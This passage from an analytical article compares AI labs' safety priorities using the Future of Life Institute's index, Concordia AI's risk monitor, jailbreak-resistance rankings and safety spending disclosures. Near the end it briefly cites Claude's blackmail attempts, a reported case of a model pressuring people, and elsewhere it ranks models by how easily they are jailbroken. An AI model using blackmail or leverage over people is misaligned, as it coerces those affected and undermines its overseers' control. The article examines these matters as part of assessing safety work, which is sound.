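The index may favour American ways of working. A company can improve its grade by publishing a safety framework or answering the institute's survey, and Chinese companies are less used to doing either. The institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and the panel includes Yi Zeng, a professor in Beijing.

In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute said that reviewers had commended Chinese companies for practices required by domestic rules, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. In the later summer edition, the institute attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", and described leaving the whole subject to the government as "complete passivity". The later assessment is more useful for judging priorities, because companies have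 to obey the rules whether or not they care about the risk.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy should improve its F for safety frameworks in the next edition, since the lack of a published framework was one of the main criticisms. The reviewers could also consider whether DeepSeek had followed the policy. A published policy alone shouldn't earn a high grade, because the index found that reassuring words from leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their commercial behaviour or their positions on legislation.

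### Risks in the models themselves

Concordia AI's risk monitor tests models instead of grading companies' documents. In May 2026, Concordia found better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. On 12 August, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Risk can rise even as safeguards improve. Suppose an index multiplies a model's score for dangerous abilities by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model that scores 40 and fails 20% of the time would have an index of 8. If its successor scores 80 and fails 15% of the time, the index rises to 12. Concordia may calculate its indices differently, but because abilities can grow faster than safeguards improve, a lab can't show it is keeping risk down by pointing only to improved refusals.

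Concordia also launched a new version of the monitor on 19 July, between the two announcements, so part of the increase could come from different tests or a different set of models. Several updates using the same method would give firmer evidence of a trend.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, has compared how hard different models are to jailbreak. According to the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest, followed by Gemini and Grok, with Chinese models the easiest. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but Concordia's monitor in Beijing gives a similar order.

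The growth in Chinese research has not been enough to give Chinese models safeguards as strong as those of American models. This is less surprising given that most of the authors work at universities and don't control what companies release. A professor can publish a better way to resist jailbreaks, but Alibaba or DeepSeek still has to commit staff time and computing power to use it.

### Spending and staff

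Spending would be better evidence of a company's priorities than a count of papers, but the available figures measure different things. Anthropic has said how many people it was moving to safety and security, OpenAI has said how much extra computing its monitoring uses, and ByteDance has advertised ten research jobs. None of these is a total budget for alignment research. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models' weights, so its reviewers could not compare this spending either.

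Anthropic and Zhipu both have public shareholders and have to publish accounts. Accounting rules generally require a total for research and development but not a separate figure for safety. A company can volunteer one, and investors would then need to know what it included.

Suppose one company spends $50 million a year on "safety", with $40 million going to content filters and registration tests and $10 million to research on loss of control. Another spends $20 million, all of it on that research. The first company has the larger safety budget but spends half as much on frontier safety research. If the first company's total research budget is $500 million a year and the second's is $2 billion, the first spends 2% of its research budget on frontier safety and the second spends 1%, so the first would have the stronger claim to treat it as a priority despite spending less.

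Papers can't replace these figures because they seldom show how much computing power the research used. One project might test a small open model on a few chips, while another might require a company to train several large models with deliberate faults, yet each could count as one paper. A list of the Superalignment team's publications wouldn't have shown the experiments it couldn't run when OpenAI's managers refused its requests for computing power.

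Companies also benefit from what they publish. Amodei has said that interpretability research helped Anthropic recruit, and a technical paper on a new model advertises that model. These benefits less easily explain why companies publish results that embarrass them, such as Claude's blackmail attempts or DeepSeek's jailbreak rate.
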